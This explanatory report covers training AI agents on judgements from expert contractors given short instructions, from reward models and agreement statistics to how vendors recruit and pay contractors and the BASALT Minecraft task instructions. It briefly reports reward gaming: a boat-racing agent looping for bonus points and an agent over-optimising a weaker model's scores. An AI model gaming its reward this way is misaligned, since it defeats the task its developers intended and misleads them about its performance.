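# Training AI agents on feedback from expert contractors who get little written instruction

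## What the method is and how it works

AI developers can train their systems on the judgement of skilled professionals. They hire doctors, lawyers, bankers or programmers to do some of the work themselves or assess the system's attempts at it, then adjust the system to match. By late 2026 this was an established business. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs. Developers give these experts long written guidance in some projects, but in others they provide only a sentence or a paragraph and rely on the experts to know what good work looks like.

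Developers use human feedback because there is rarely a formula for scoring skilled work. In reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a system by trial and error, the designer writes a rule that assigns a numerical reward, and training pushes the system towards whatever increases it. A careless rule produces strange results. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to loop forever collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. Legal work is even harder to score by rule. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that courtroom wins are a poor measure of a brief's quality, because bad facts or clearly favourable law can decide a case however good the brief is.

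### An agent that reviews leases

In a hypothetical case, a software company wants an AI system that reviews commercial leases for clients who are about to rent an office. The system searches the lease for clauses on rent increases, repairs and early termination, then writes a review of the risks. The company has engineers but no property lawyers, so it hires some by the hour. It shows the lawyers pairs of reviews of the same lease and gives them one line of instruction: "prefer the review you would send to a client".

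The lease system is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. For agents built on language models, *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) counts as an action whatever the agent outputs at its turn, such as a tool call (a command to a search engine or a database) or a message to the user. An observation is whatever comes back. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, in which observations and actions alternate. The lease agent's trajectory would contain every search, every passage returned, and the finished review.

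The property lawyers are expert contractors, meaning people with tested or proven skill in the task's field whom the developer pays by the hour or by the item but does not employ. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and need no professional background, are not expert contractors. Neither are professional annotators, who label data for a living but may know nothing about leases. The distinction matters because much of the published evidence comes from crowdworkers and annotators, or from AI models used in place of experts.

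The lawyers' one line of guidance is an example of a brief instruction, which is a sentence to a few paragraphs long and states the goal but does not settle most hard cases. The lawyers have to decide whether the client wants to see every risk or only the ones worth arguing about, and whether a blunt review is better than a diplomatic one. This room to decide what counts as good is their discretion. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) borrows the word from legal theory, where it describes the latitude of judges.

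A reward model is a model that the developer trains on human judgements to score behaviour, so that the agent can then train against the score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that having people score each of the agent's actions directly takes too much effort, that training stalls while it waits for each score, and that people find it hard to give consistent numbers. The lawyers instead judge hundreds or thousands of reviews, and the reward model scores the far larger number that the agent produces in training.

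### The training loop

The developer starts by picking a task, recruiting people who can judge how well it is done, and briefing them. The briefing can be very short. Shah and colleagues' contest, set in the video game Minecraft, allowed feedback from contractors who already knew the game and had under 30 minutes of further instruction.

Next, the developer runs the agent on a batch of tasks and chooses what to show the experts. An expert who sees a whole trajectory has the full context, but a single verdict on it doesn't tell the developer which step went wrong. Verdicts on individual steps are easier to train on but tedious to give. The company building the lease agent might show the lawyers only the finished reviews. This is quick, but the lawyers can't tell whether the agent found a clause by careful reading or by luck.

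The experts then give feedback, in one or more of four forms.

A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, and the developer trains the agent to imitate it. For example, a property lawyer might review a lease from start to finish while software logs each search they run and each sentence they write.

In a comparison, an expert picks the better of two outputs or trajectories, and in a ranking they put more than two in order. For example, a lawyer reads two reviews of the same lease and picks the better one.

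A critique is a written statement of what is wrong or right in an output and why, and a correction is the action or text the expert would substitute for a faulty one. The lawyer might write that the agent overlooked a clause making the tenant pay for structural repairs, then supply the missing paragraph.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for marking answers to a particular task. The lawyer might give three points for spotting the repair clause and deduct two for citing a clause that isn't in the lease. A person or an AI model then marks each review against the list.

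How developers train the agent depends on the form of the feedback. They usually use demonstrations and corrections for supervised fine-tuning, which directly adjusts the agent to make the expert's action more probable in the same situation. They usually use comparisons to train a reward model to give the preferred output the higher score. The agent then attempts many tasks, and reinforcement learning makes its higher-scoring behaviour more probable. A rubric can provide the score without a separate reward model. Some methods combine these approaches, and others train the agent on comparisons without a reward model.

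The developer then runs the improved agent and repeats the process. This is necessary because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. Suppose the lawyers tended to prefer reviews that cited more clauses, because in the early batches those were the careful ones. An agent trained hard on this pattern will end up citing everything. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used a strong AI model in place of the human expert in its experiments. Training an agent on a weaker model's scores at first raised its scores from the strong model too. Within a few hundred training steps, the agent was over-optimising, improving its scores from the weaker model at the expense of those from the strong one.

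The usual remedy is to collect fresh feedback on the new behaviour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. The researchers retrained their reward models and assistants roughly weekly for about five weeks, giving each new assistant to crowdworkers, who clearly preferred the results. Some of that gain could have come from the crowdworkers getting better at the job, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with the amount of data held fixed. It also supported the conclusion that fresh feedback improved the assistant.

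### Why demonstrations are not enough

Many projects start with a simpler method, which is to train the agent to copy demonstrations, such as a few thousand lease reviews by lawyers. These demonstrations contain very little about how to recover from the agent's mistakes, because good lawyers make very few of them. An agent that copies the lawyers imperfectly will sooner or later reach a situation they never faced, such as being halfway through the wrong version of a lease, and have no example to follow.

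Zeng and colleagues trained three smaller AI models on demonstrations from a larger one. On a customer-service benchmark for airlines and shops, this raised every smaller model's success rate, in one case from 24.5 to 50.4 per cent. On a simulated online store, where the larger model made the right purchase 53 per cent of the time, the smaller models fell from between 24 and 43 per cent before training to between 15 and 19 per cent after it. They kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. Training on demonstrations alone can therefore work well, but the developer cannot count on it.

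Imitation also weights actions by how often they occur rather than how much they matter. Shah and colleagues, for example, gave agents the Minecraft task of creating a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Their baseline agent, trained only on human demonstrations, learned to walk up to waterfalls but did not typically make one. This is probably because placing the water is a tiny fraction of the actions in a demonstration, even though the task depends on it. A person comparing two videos would notice the missing waterfall immediately.

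People can judge some tasks that they can't perform. Nobody can easily demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged simulated robot, but Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught one to do it using about 900 of their own comparisons of its behaviour. Skilled office work can pose a milder version of this problem. A lawyer may be able to tell which of two reviews of a 200-page lease is better without having the time to write either. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an agent trained only to imitate struggles to surpass the person it imitates, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

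### Should the instructions be short?

The developer has to decide how much instruction to give the experts who judge the agent's work. The main argument for brief instructions is that the experts know things the developer cannot write down. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Yang and colleagues found that 51 practising lawyers identified better work more reliably by comparing pieces of work than by marking them against a rubric. They suggest that one possible reason is that legal work has qualities, such as persuasive force and strategic judgement, that experienced lawyers recognise but struggle to list in advance. Their study could not rule out the simpler explanation that comparing two pieces of work is easier than scoring one.

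Short instructions also let a project start sooner. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) notes that writing a good manual takes knowledge of the subject and of the material that people will label. Annotators then need time to learn the manual. Manuals can also be very long, and the one that Facebook's content moderators used ran to 300 pages. The lease company hired property lawyers because it lacked their knowledge, so it would struggle to write a good manual itself. If it gives the lawyers a one-line instruction instead, they can start the same day.

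Third, the method affects whose opinions the agent learns. Bai and colleagues said that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let their crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. This replaces much or all of the developer's own view with the crowdworkers' views. At one stage roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 per cent of the data, so most of it reflected a small group's interpretation of "helpful".

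The argument against the method is that this same freedom lets experts give conflicting feedback without making a mistake. Two property lawyers can follow the one-line instruction and want opposite things. One acts for small tenants who have never seen a lease, and sends them a full explanation of every risk. The other acts for retail chains with their own legal departments, and sends a page with the three points worth negotiating. Shown a long review and a short one, the two lawyers will disagree about which is better, but the company sees only their conflicting choices. The reward model may learn that length hardly matters, or it may learn the preference of whichever lawyer works more hours, neither of which the company asked for.

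Röttger and colleagues would say that the company's instructions should depend on what it wants the data for. It should invite subjective judgement and keep the disagreements if it wants to learn how different lawyers think, but write the standard down if it wants an agent that applies one standard consistently. If it doesn't choose, the data will serve neither purpose. This is a serious objection to brief instructions, because a developer training a single agent usually wants one standard, even if it hopes the experts already share it.

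The other complaint is that the method leaves no record of the standard the experts applied. Buyl and colleagues point out that a bare choice between two outputs doesn't show the annotator's reasons or how they weighed one principle against another. If the lease agent later turns out to give clients too much detail, the company cannot look up which lawyers wanted that, or why. A longer manual would only partly fix this. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators in most projects don't note which guideline they relied on for each item, so even where written rules exist, nobody can tell which rule led to which label. Asking the experts for a line of explanation would preserve some of this information, but it would take more of their time.

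### What counts as agreement

A developer can look for hidden differences by giving the same items to more than one expert. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people give the same judgement. If two property lawyers judge the same 100 pairs of lease reviews and pick the same review in 70, their agreement rate is 70 per cent.

That figure sounds better than it is, because the agreement rate includes matches made by luck. Two people who choose between two reviews by tossing coins will agree about 50 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common than the other. If two lawyers sort clauses into "fine" and "risky" and each calls 80 per cent of them fine, they would match by luck on 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Röttger and colleagues asked 20 annotators whether they personally found each of 200 Twitter posts hateful. The agreement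 rate was 73.9 per cent, but Fleiss' kappa, which puts chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, was only 0.20. This implies that luck alone would have produced a rate of about 67 per cent.

A study by Yang and colleagues is the nearest real counterpart to the lease example, though nobody trained an agent on its lawyers' verdicts. The lawyers compared AI-written legal work that the researchers had generated at three levels of quality. A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2 per cent of the time, and any two lawyers agreed 55.3 per cent of the time. The lawyers mostly saw different samples from each quality level, which probably lowers both figures. Agreement this low is still compatible with lawyers usually choosing the better work. Two lawyers who each independently favour the better work two times in three will agree on only about 56 per cent of pairs,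 and combining enough such verdicts can still put the work in the right order.

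## How expert contractors are found, tested and paid

The company with the lease agent has to find lawyers and decide whether to trust them before it can give them a one-line instruction. This choice matters more when the company writes down less, because the lawyers will follow their own habits wherever they have no instructions. Developers rarely publish how they choose the people who supply their training data. Makers of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, publish more because they need to persuade readers that real professionals wrote and marked the tasks.

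### Where the experts come from

A developer can find experts by advertising on an open freelance site, asking experts it already works with to recommend colleagues, or paying a vendor, a company that recruits experts and sells their work. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI for InstructGPT, a language model that it trained to follow users' instructions. A team at the Chinese technology company ByteDance gathered more than 1,000 experts for its benchmark *Xpertbench* (2026) through direct registration, referrals and vendors.

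A vendor may reach experts through another recruiter. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a Chinese version of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. She saw a LinkedIn post from Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, one of the largest vendors, where she was asked to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab, but a few weeks later, still out of work, she did the interview.

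Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this work after hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Other contractors are practicing professionals, such as Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own firm who takes AI training work in slow months, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). A vendor could list both Kubik and a new law graduate as legal experts, though only Kubik has been accountable to clients.

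### Credentials and interviews

The vendor or developer next checks that candidates are who they say they are. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those who passed averaged 14 years' experience.

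Microsoft left most of the recruiting and testing of experts to its vendors, LinkedIn, Mercor and Micro1, when it built a test of how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, say that the vendors tested candidates' skills, checked that they could write clearly, reviewed their past employers and seniority, and had them interviewed by a recruiter or an AI. The writing check is sensible because an accountant who can see that a forecast is wrong but can't explain why will write poor critiques.

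Vendors have far more candidates than their staff could meet, so they use AI interviewers. According to Contrary Research, Mercor's founders decided in mid-2023 that manual hiring could not scale and built a tool that runs structured 20-minute video interviews. The company had 30 full-time employees when its annual recurring revenue reached $50 million. Katya's AI interviewer, a male voice called Melvin, seemed to have read her résumé and asked specific questions about it. An interview like this can probably catch someone who has invented a career, but it is weaker evidence that a candidate will judge an agent's work well.

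### Trial tasks, onboarding and removal

A trial task directly tests whether candidates can do the work. Candidates for *Xpertbench* sat an exam in their field and then did a sample of the real work under the same instructions as the full project. At least one senior annotator reviewed each sample and accepted it, returned it for revision or rejected it. The team also excluded experts whose work was weak or inconsistent.

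OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT almost entirely with work samples. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several outputs by quality, and the researchers measured how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also replied to delicate prompts, with each reply scored from 1 to 7, and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75 per cent agreement on the flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 on the written replies, then used their own judgment for the final choice.

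It is unclear how much this screening achieved. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them. They agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened contractors did (77 against 73 per cent), and the two groups had similar preferences between models. The test may still have helped with sensitive material, which was its main focus but made up only a small part of the data.

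A test like OpenAI's also needs someone who already knows the right answers, and the lease company has no property lawyers. It could instead show every candidate the same ten pairs of reviews with the one-line instruction, and ask them to explain each choice in a sentence. The lawyer who writes for small tenants and the one who writes for retail chains would give different reasons, and the company could decide which lawyer it wanted before training anything. This is probably the most useful check for a developer that plans to give brief instructions, because it shows how people choose when the instructions don't give them the answer.

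Onboarding ranges from careful to hurried. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Early on a Sunday evening, Mercor emailed Katya her second offer, to assess conversations between a chatbot and its users. The company told her to sign a contract and join a video briefing 45 minutes later.

The documented pools of expert contractors differ in size and seniority, and nearly all were used to evaluate AI models rather than train them. For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) recruited bankers, consultants and lawyers through Mercor to write and check office tasks for AI agents.

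| Project | People | Experience | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors | No professional minimum stated | Training and evaluation |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | At least 4 years, average 14 | Evaluation |
| APEX-Agents | 256 experts | Mean 12.9 years, median 11 | Evaluation |
| Xpertbench | More than 1,000 experts | At least 3 years | Evaluation |
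| Office Comprehension Benchmark | 49 experts in 12 industries | Average about 10 years | Evaluation |

Only the InstructGPT contractors in the table produced training data, and OpenAI did not choose them for professional knowledge. The other four pools show how carefully a company can screen experts for a test set it will publish, but an ordinary training project may screen less thoroughly. Some of the same people probably do both kinds of work, since Mercor supplied experts for two of these benchmarks and also sells training data.

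### What "expert" means, and what it adds

"Expert" can mean that someone holds a qualification, has done the job for years, or has shown that they can do the task. A criminal defence lawyer is qualified but may never have read a commercial lease. A lawyer who has negotiated leases for 15 years has relevant experience but might skim the tenth AI-written review of the day. The 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences in ByteDance's pool are credentials, while GDPval's 14-year average is a measure of experience. Only quizzes, exams and trial tasks give any evidence of performance, and vendors seldom publish the results.

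*MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) gives some idea of what expertise adds, though it uses the word "expert" loosely. Experts, crowdworkers and an AI model all sorted 19,422 YouTube videos into harmful and harmless. The experts were ten students of communication and digital media with extensive training in the study's definitions of harm. The crowdworkers were 544 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk with good records there but no training for the study. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, released in 2023.

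The researchers treated the students' labels as correct and measured how closely the others matched them using AUC, a score on which 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.70 and the crowdworkers 0.52. The students labelled 78 per cent of the videos harmful, the crowdworkers 65 per cent and GPT-4-Turbo 54 per cent. The students could themselves have been wrong, and there was no independent answer to show whose labels were closest to the truth.

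The students were at least more consistent than the crowdworkers. When several students labelled the same video, they gave the same verdict 88 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because they called most videos harmful, but the chance-corrected score still works out at about 0.6, compared with 0.21 for the crowdworkers on a similar scale.

Training and time could explain much of this gap. The crowdworkers earned $2 for 25 videos and took a median of 18 minutes, or about 44 seconds a video, while the students worked over four months. The five screening questions excluded only about 6 per cent of the crowdworkers. So the study supports training people and giving them time, but it can't show what years in a profession would add.

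Experienced professionals don't all judge work by the same standard. GDPval's graders, who compared pieces of work from their own occupations, agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. Strict entry requirements may keep out people who don't know the job, but they don't remove these differences in judgement.

Few studies count professionals' mistakes. In one check, Vidgen and colleagues gave 96 of their tasks to experts who had not written or reviewed them. The tasks took an average of 1.37 hours, compared with an estimated 1.70, so the estimates were about 24 per cent too high. (The paper gives 33 per cent, apparently because it compares the measured time with the estimate for all 480 tasks.) The experts also found minor problems in a tenth of the tasks. These errors are not alarming, and the people who did the tasks may have been unusually quick, but experts' estimates about their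 own field still need checking.

Experts need patience and the ability to write marking criteria, as well as professional knowledge. Shaik and colleagues found that their experts reliably wrote correct answers but typically needed two or three rounds of revision to write criteria that an AI judge could apply. In another part of the study, annotators with general office skills answered questions about files in a single pass. They met 45.9 per cent of the criteria on spreadsheets, where the weakest of three AI models met 61.0 per cent. On Word documents, such annotators met 78.6 per cent and beat two of the three models. A developer that wants every figure in a lease review checked may do better to use software for that and the lawyer for questions of judgement.

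### The vendors

The vendors grew because computers can grade programming but few other kinds of skilled work. According to 科技迷M, AI developers have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can define good work in other fields. Mercor began in 2023 as a site that matched technology companies with engineers overseas, and changed its business after AI developers kept asking it for professionals to produce training data.

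By August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report by Lora Kelley. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports valuations of $10 billion for Mercor, $25 billion for its rival Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing, a smaller competitor. Handshake, which started as a job site for students, has also entered the business. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg attribute both companies' growth to demand for lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade AI models' answers. Scale AI, which supplied some of the InstructGPT contractors, competes for the same professionals.

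Advertised pay varies widely. In November 2026, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) found vendors recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reports lower maximum rates for other specialists, and describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. At the low end, some of Mercor's general projects have paid $16 an hour, less than a sixtieth of the $1,000 in Advisor Perspectives' headline.

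These rates are a poor guide to what contractors take home. If Mercor pays $4 million a day, seven days a week, its 30,000 contractors average roughly $930 a week. At $100 an hour, that is a little over nine hours of work. Either most contractors earn much less than the specialists' rate or they don't get many hours, and the reports of cancelled projects suggest that a shortage of work is part of the problem.

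### Cancelled projects, monitoring and employment status

Katya's first project had hundreds of people on it. It paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker, askhoma, describes a similar experience. The project was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months, but it provided 10 hours a week for two weeks and then ended one morning without notice, which surprised even the person running it.

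The best-known case is Musen, a Mercor project for Meta. In November 2025 Mercor told its contractors that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which reproduces reporting by Business Insider, more than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, and several had recently heard it would last until the end of the year. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which part. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor then offered the contractors a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. At those rates most of this was not expert work, but the professionals' accounts suggest that they get no more warning when a project ends.

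Vendors also monitor contractors closely while they work. Katya had to install monitoring software before she could start, and Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle* reports complaints from Mercor contractors about intrusive surveillance. Contractors may not know what the vendor is measuring. Longreads quotes Dzieza as saying that each platform has a "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics", which contractors have to satisfy to make decent money. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, lists unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training and sudden loss of access to work among the problems these workers face.

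Contractors have little room to negotiate. One contractor, Kittel, asked Mercor to change a contract term she considered an overreach. The AI assistant Melvin replied by email that the company could not amend the contract, The Lowdown Blog reports. Mercor says the contract covers a worker's own writing, code or other intellectual property only if the worker chooses to use it in a project.

These working conditions bear on a legal dispute over whether the workers are contractors or employees. In the United States, an independent contractor generally has no right to a minimum wage or overtime, and in return is supposed to control how the work gets done. Workers have sued Scale AI and Surge AI in California, arguing that the companies should have treated them as employees. Mercor says publicly that people on its platform choose when and how much to work, which askhoma calls a common refrain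 in the industry. Monitoring software and briefings at 45 minutes' notice are hard to reconcile with that argument, although a contractor can turn a project down. A ruling against the vendors would probably make short projects more expensive to start and stop.

### What contractors don't learn about the work

Nobody told Katya whose AI she was training or what it was for. Her managers referred only to "the client". She wrote questions that a user might ask, ideal answers to them, and long lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, and her work then went to reviewers.

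Keeping the product secret from contractors is a particular problem when instructions are brief. The lease company's lawyers already judge reviews with their own clients in mind, and they would have no reason to do otherwise if the vendor didn't tell them what the product was. If they knew the agent was for people renting their first office, most would probably favour a review that explains its terms. Otherwise, the company might attribute their disagreement to differences of professional opinion, when much of it arose because the company withheld that information.

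Developers have good reasons to withhold some information from experts. A developer may not want competitors to know what it is working on, and graders who know which company's model wrote an answer may favour it. GDPval removed model names from the files its experts compared to prevent this bias, but reports that some models had recognisable styles. A developer can hide its own name and the model's and still tell experts who will read their work and how those readers will use it.

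Contractors on a long project can learn some of this as they work. InstructGPT's contractors could ask the researchers questions, and the researchers rewrote confusing instructions. Someone whose project ends after two days or two weeks gets few such chances. In the television worker's case, the chat channels, shared documents and office hours disappeared within a couple of hours, along with any answers people had worked out together. The next project may have a different client and a different idea of good work.

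Secret performance measures could make this worse. A contractor who knows the work is being scored, but not what it is for, has a reason to copy whatever passed review last time. The feedback could then look more consistent while the developer learns less about what the expert really thinks. Naming the intended reader would add one sentence to the instruction and give the expert a better goal.

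## What a brief instruction says and what it leaves open

A developer can use a short instruction to name the reader and to tell contractors what they have to work with, when to stop, what they must not do and how long to spend. Contractors decide for themselves whatever the instruction leaves out.

Developers rarely publish the instructions they give to professionals. One of the fullest public examples comes from BASALT, a contest based on the video game Minecraft. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) prints the exact instructions that paid players received for recording demonstrations. Minecraft players explore a landscape of blocks, which they can dig up and build with.

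The project hired 20 contractors through Upwork at $20 an hour, and three members of the contest team also contributed recordings. The advertisement did not ask for Minecraft experience, but people without it did not stay. Before recording for BASALT, all 20 contractors had worked on other Minecraft datasets and were used to the recording software and to written instructions. They were in effect practised players, and much of what they needed to know was never in the instructions. A newcomer given the same paragraph of instructions might have done worse.

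### The parts of an instruction

The players recorded four tasks, each with its own instruction.

| | Find a cave | Make a waterfall | Build an animal pen | Build a village house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get inside a cave | A "beautiful" waterfall and a scenic view of it | A gated pen beside a house, with at least two animals of one kind | A new house in the village's style, then a brief tour |
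| Starting conditions | Not stated | Mountains, a water bucket, tools | A village, fence posts, food to lure animals | A village, stone tools, building blocks |
| Stopping condition | Quit once inside | Quit with the waterfall in view | Quit when done | Quit when done |
| Prohibitions | Digging down from the surface | None | Harming the village, mixing animals | Harming the village |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |

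Each instruction also had a sixth part, a link to an example recording.

Prohibitions often rule out shortcuts. A skilled player who wants to find a cave quickly might dig straight down until they hit one. An agent that imitated them would learn to dig instead of search, which is presumably why the researchers banned digging straight down.

The agents also had to learn when to stop. Minecraft has no camera, so in the waterfall task the player's last view before quitting serves as the picture. The average cave recording lasts 60 seconds at 20 frames a second, or about 1,200 recorded actions, and only the last few show the agent when to stop.

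Teams in the previous year's contest, which used an earlier set of recordings, had trouble getting their agents to end an attempt at the right time. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the second-placed team let its agent end an attempt only when it was confident enough, because it tended to stop too early. In the cave task, the winners wrote a rule that ended the attempt when an image classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave, instead of relying on imitation for this step.

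### The words that needed explaining

The cave and waterfall instructions are about 40 and 45 words long, and those for the two village tasks are about 190 words each. Much of the extra length explains a few phrases, especially "don't harm the village". The researchers gave examples of harm for both village tasks: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. They allowed digging around a house because players might need to reshape the ground there.

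Skill at the game would not have told players what "harm" meant, and it could have made things worse. In ordinary play, little stops a player from taking a village's animals, and someone who needs two cows in five minutes will look first in the nearest pen. The researchers had to give an explicit instruction because they wanted players to drop a habit that the game normally rewards.

The researchers also had to explain "in the style of the village". The contest's public description, AIcrowd's *BuildVillageHouse*, uses the phrase without explaining it. The contractors' version adds that players need not copy another house exactly, and that the researchers were more interested in slight deviations. Without that sentence, a conscientious contractor might have copied the nearest house block by block, and the agents' training data would have been much less varied.

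The researchers let the players decide what "beautiful" and "scenic" meant, with the example recording as a guide. This was sensible because they had chosen the task partly to test agents on human taste, and defining "beautiful" would have replaced the players' taste with their own.

More text also gave the researchers more chances to contradict themselves. They allowed contractors to put rabbits in the pen, but their summary of the task lists only chickens, cows, sheep and pigs, as does the public version, AIcrowd's *CreateVillageAnimalPen*. A player who penned two rabbits would have followed the instruction and still failed the task as the contest described it. The researchers were more consistent about harm, and gave the same examples of it to the contractors and to the crowdworkers who later judged the agents' houses.

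### What the players recorded

The players produced 361 hours of play in 13,128 attempts. These fill 13,928 video files because the recorder split long attempts into five-minute files. *BEDD* counts 95 per cent of the attempts as successes, with rates from 92 per cent for the house to 98 per cent for the waterfall.

"Success" here means only that the player ended the attempt, rather than dying or running out of time. Nobody checked every pen for two animals of the same kind. The label is sometimes wrong. In one cave attempt, the player quit in under two seconds, probably by a misclick, and this counts as a success. In several other attempts, the player made a waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out, which counts as a failure.

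The largest documented misreading came from one player who, in 67 attempts, found a cave, explored it, then came out and looked for others. If all 67 attempts ran out of time, this person accounts for about a sixth of the cave task's failures. A longer instruction might not have helped, since the existing one plainly told players to quit once they were inside. Someone needed to watch the player's first few recordings and point out the mistake. The file names include a pseudonym for each player, so it was at least possible to trace the pattern to one person afterwards.

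Milani and colleagues found these cases by sorting the recordings on various measures and looking at the extremes. They estimate that such cases make up less than 1 per cent of the data and doubt that they would affect training, but they did not watch all of the recordings. Their method is good at finding attempts that are unusually short or long, but it would probably miss a house that took the usual time to build and was in the wrong style. The recordings are therefore good evidence that practised players with a paragraph and an example nearly always finish and stop on time, but much weaker evidence that the players did what the researchers had in mind.

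The effect of a few bad recordings depends on the training method. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent that placed second in the 2022 contest. The agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation, then copied what the player did next. If the closest match came from one of those 67 attempts, the agent would walk past the point where it should have stopped.

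### When an expert has to use discretion

The players' freedom to decide what makes a waterfall beautiful is an example of discretion. Buyl and colleagues work out when a comparison requires discretion by asking which of two outputs, if either, each principle in a list favours.

When at least one principle favours an output and none favours the other, there is consensus, and the expert has nothing to decide. When two principles favour different outputs, there is conflict, and the expert has to choose which principle matters more. When no principle favours either output, there is indifference, and nothing on the list can explain the expert's choice.

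Principles can conflict, for example, when a user who feels tired asks a chatbot for health advice. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid frightening them. An answer that lists every possible illness may be accurate but frightening. Two annotators who accept all three principles can still prefer different answers because they rank the principles differently.

The lease company could apply the same method with the principles "cover every risk" and "keep it short". Suppose its lawyers each see 40 pairs of reviews in which one review is more thorough and the other is shorter. The lawyer for small tenants picks the thorough review 34 times (85 per cent), and the lawyer for retail chains picks it 10 times (25 per cent). The company could learn from an agreement rate that the two lawyers differ, but these percentages also show that they differ over how to weigh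 thoroughness against brevity.

Buyl and colleagues tested 21 principles on two public datasets of human judgements about chatbot answers. The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20 per cent of pairs of answers. Where the principles agreed, annotators went against them 28.9 per cent of the time in Anthropic's dataset, which came from crowdworkers, and 14 to 20 per cent of the time in the other dataset, depending on what they were judging.

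The researchers call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. They borrowed the principles from another project, so the annotators had not been working from that list. They also used an AI model, GPT-4o, to decide which answer each principle favoured. An annotator who went against the consensus may have made a mistake or had a good reason that was not on the list.

### The expert's own view or the developer's rule

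Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, in which a developer asks people for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which the developer asks them to apply a rule. In their experiment on Twitter posts, one group of crowdworkers gave personal opinions, and another used detailed criteria to answer the question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"

When a developer asks contractors for their opinions, it is hard to tell whether a disagreement between them reflects a real difference of view or a careless mistake. If the developer asks them to apply a rule instead, disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the developer can then correct the person or rewrite the rule.

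One instruction can ask for individual judgment on some points and uniform behavior on others. The BASALT researchers wanted each player's own idea of a beautiful waterfall, but they wanted everyone to treat villages the same way. They explained what they meant by harm and did not define beauty. A developer with room for only a few sentences should likewise use them to explain the points where it wants everyone to do the same thing.

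In its one-line instruction, the lease company asks each lawyer only for their own view, although it wants a single standard. Asking the lawyers to be objective would not fix this. Röttger and colleagues asked a third group the question about criteria but gave them only a one-sentence definition of hate speech. Members of this group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinions did.

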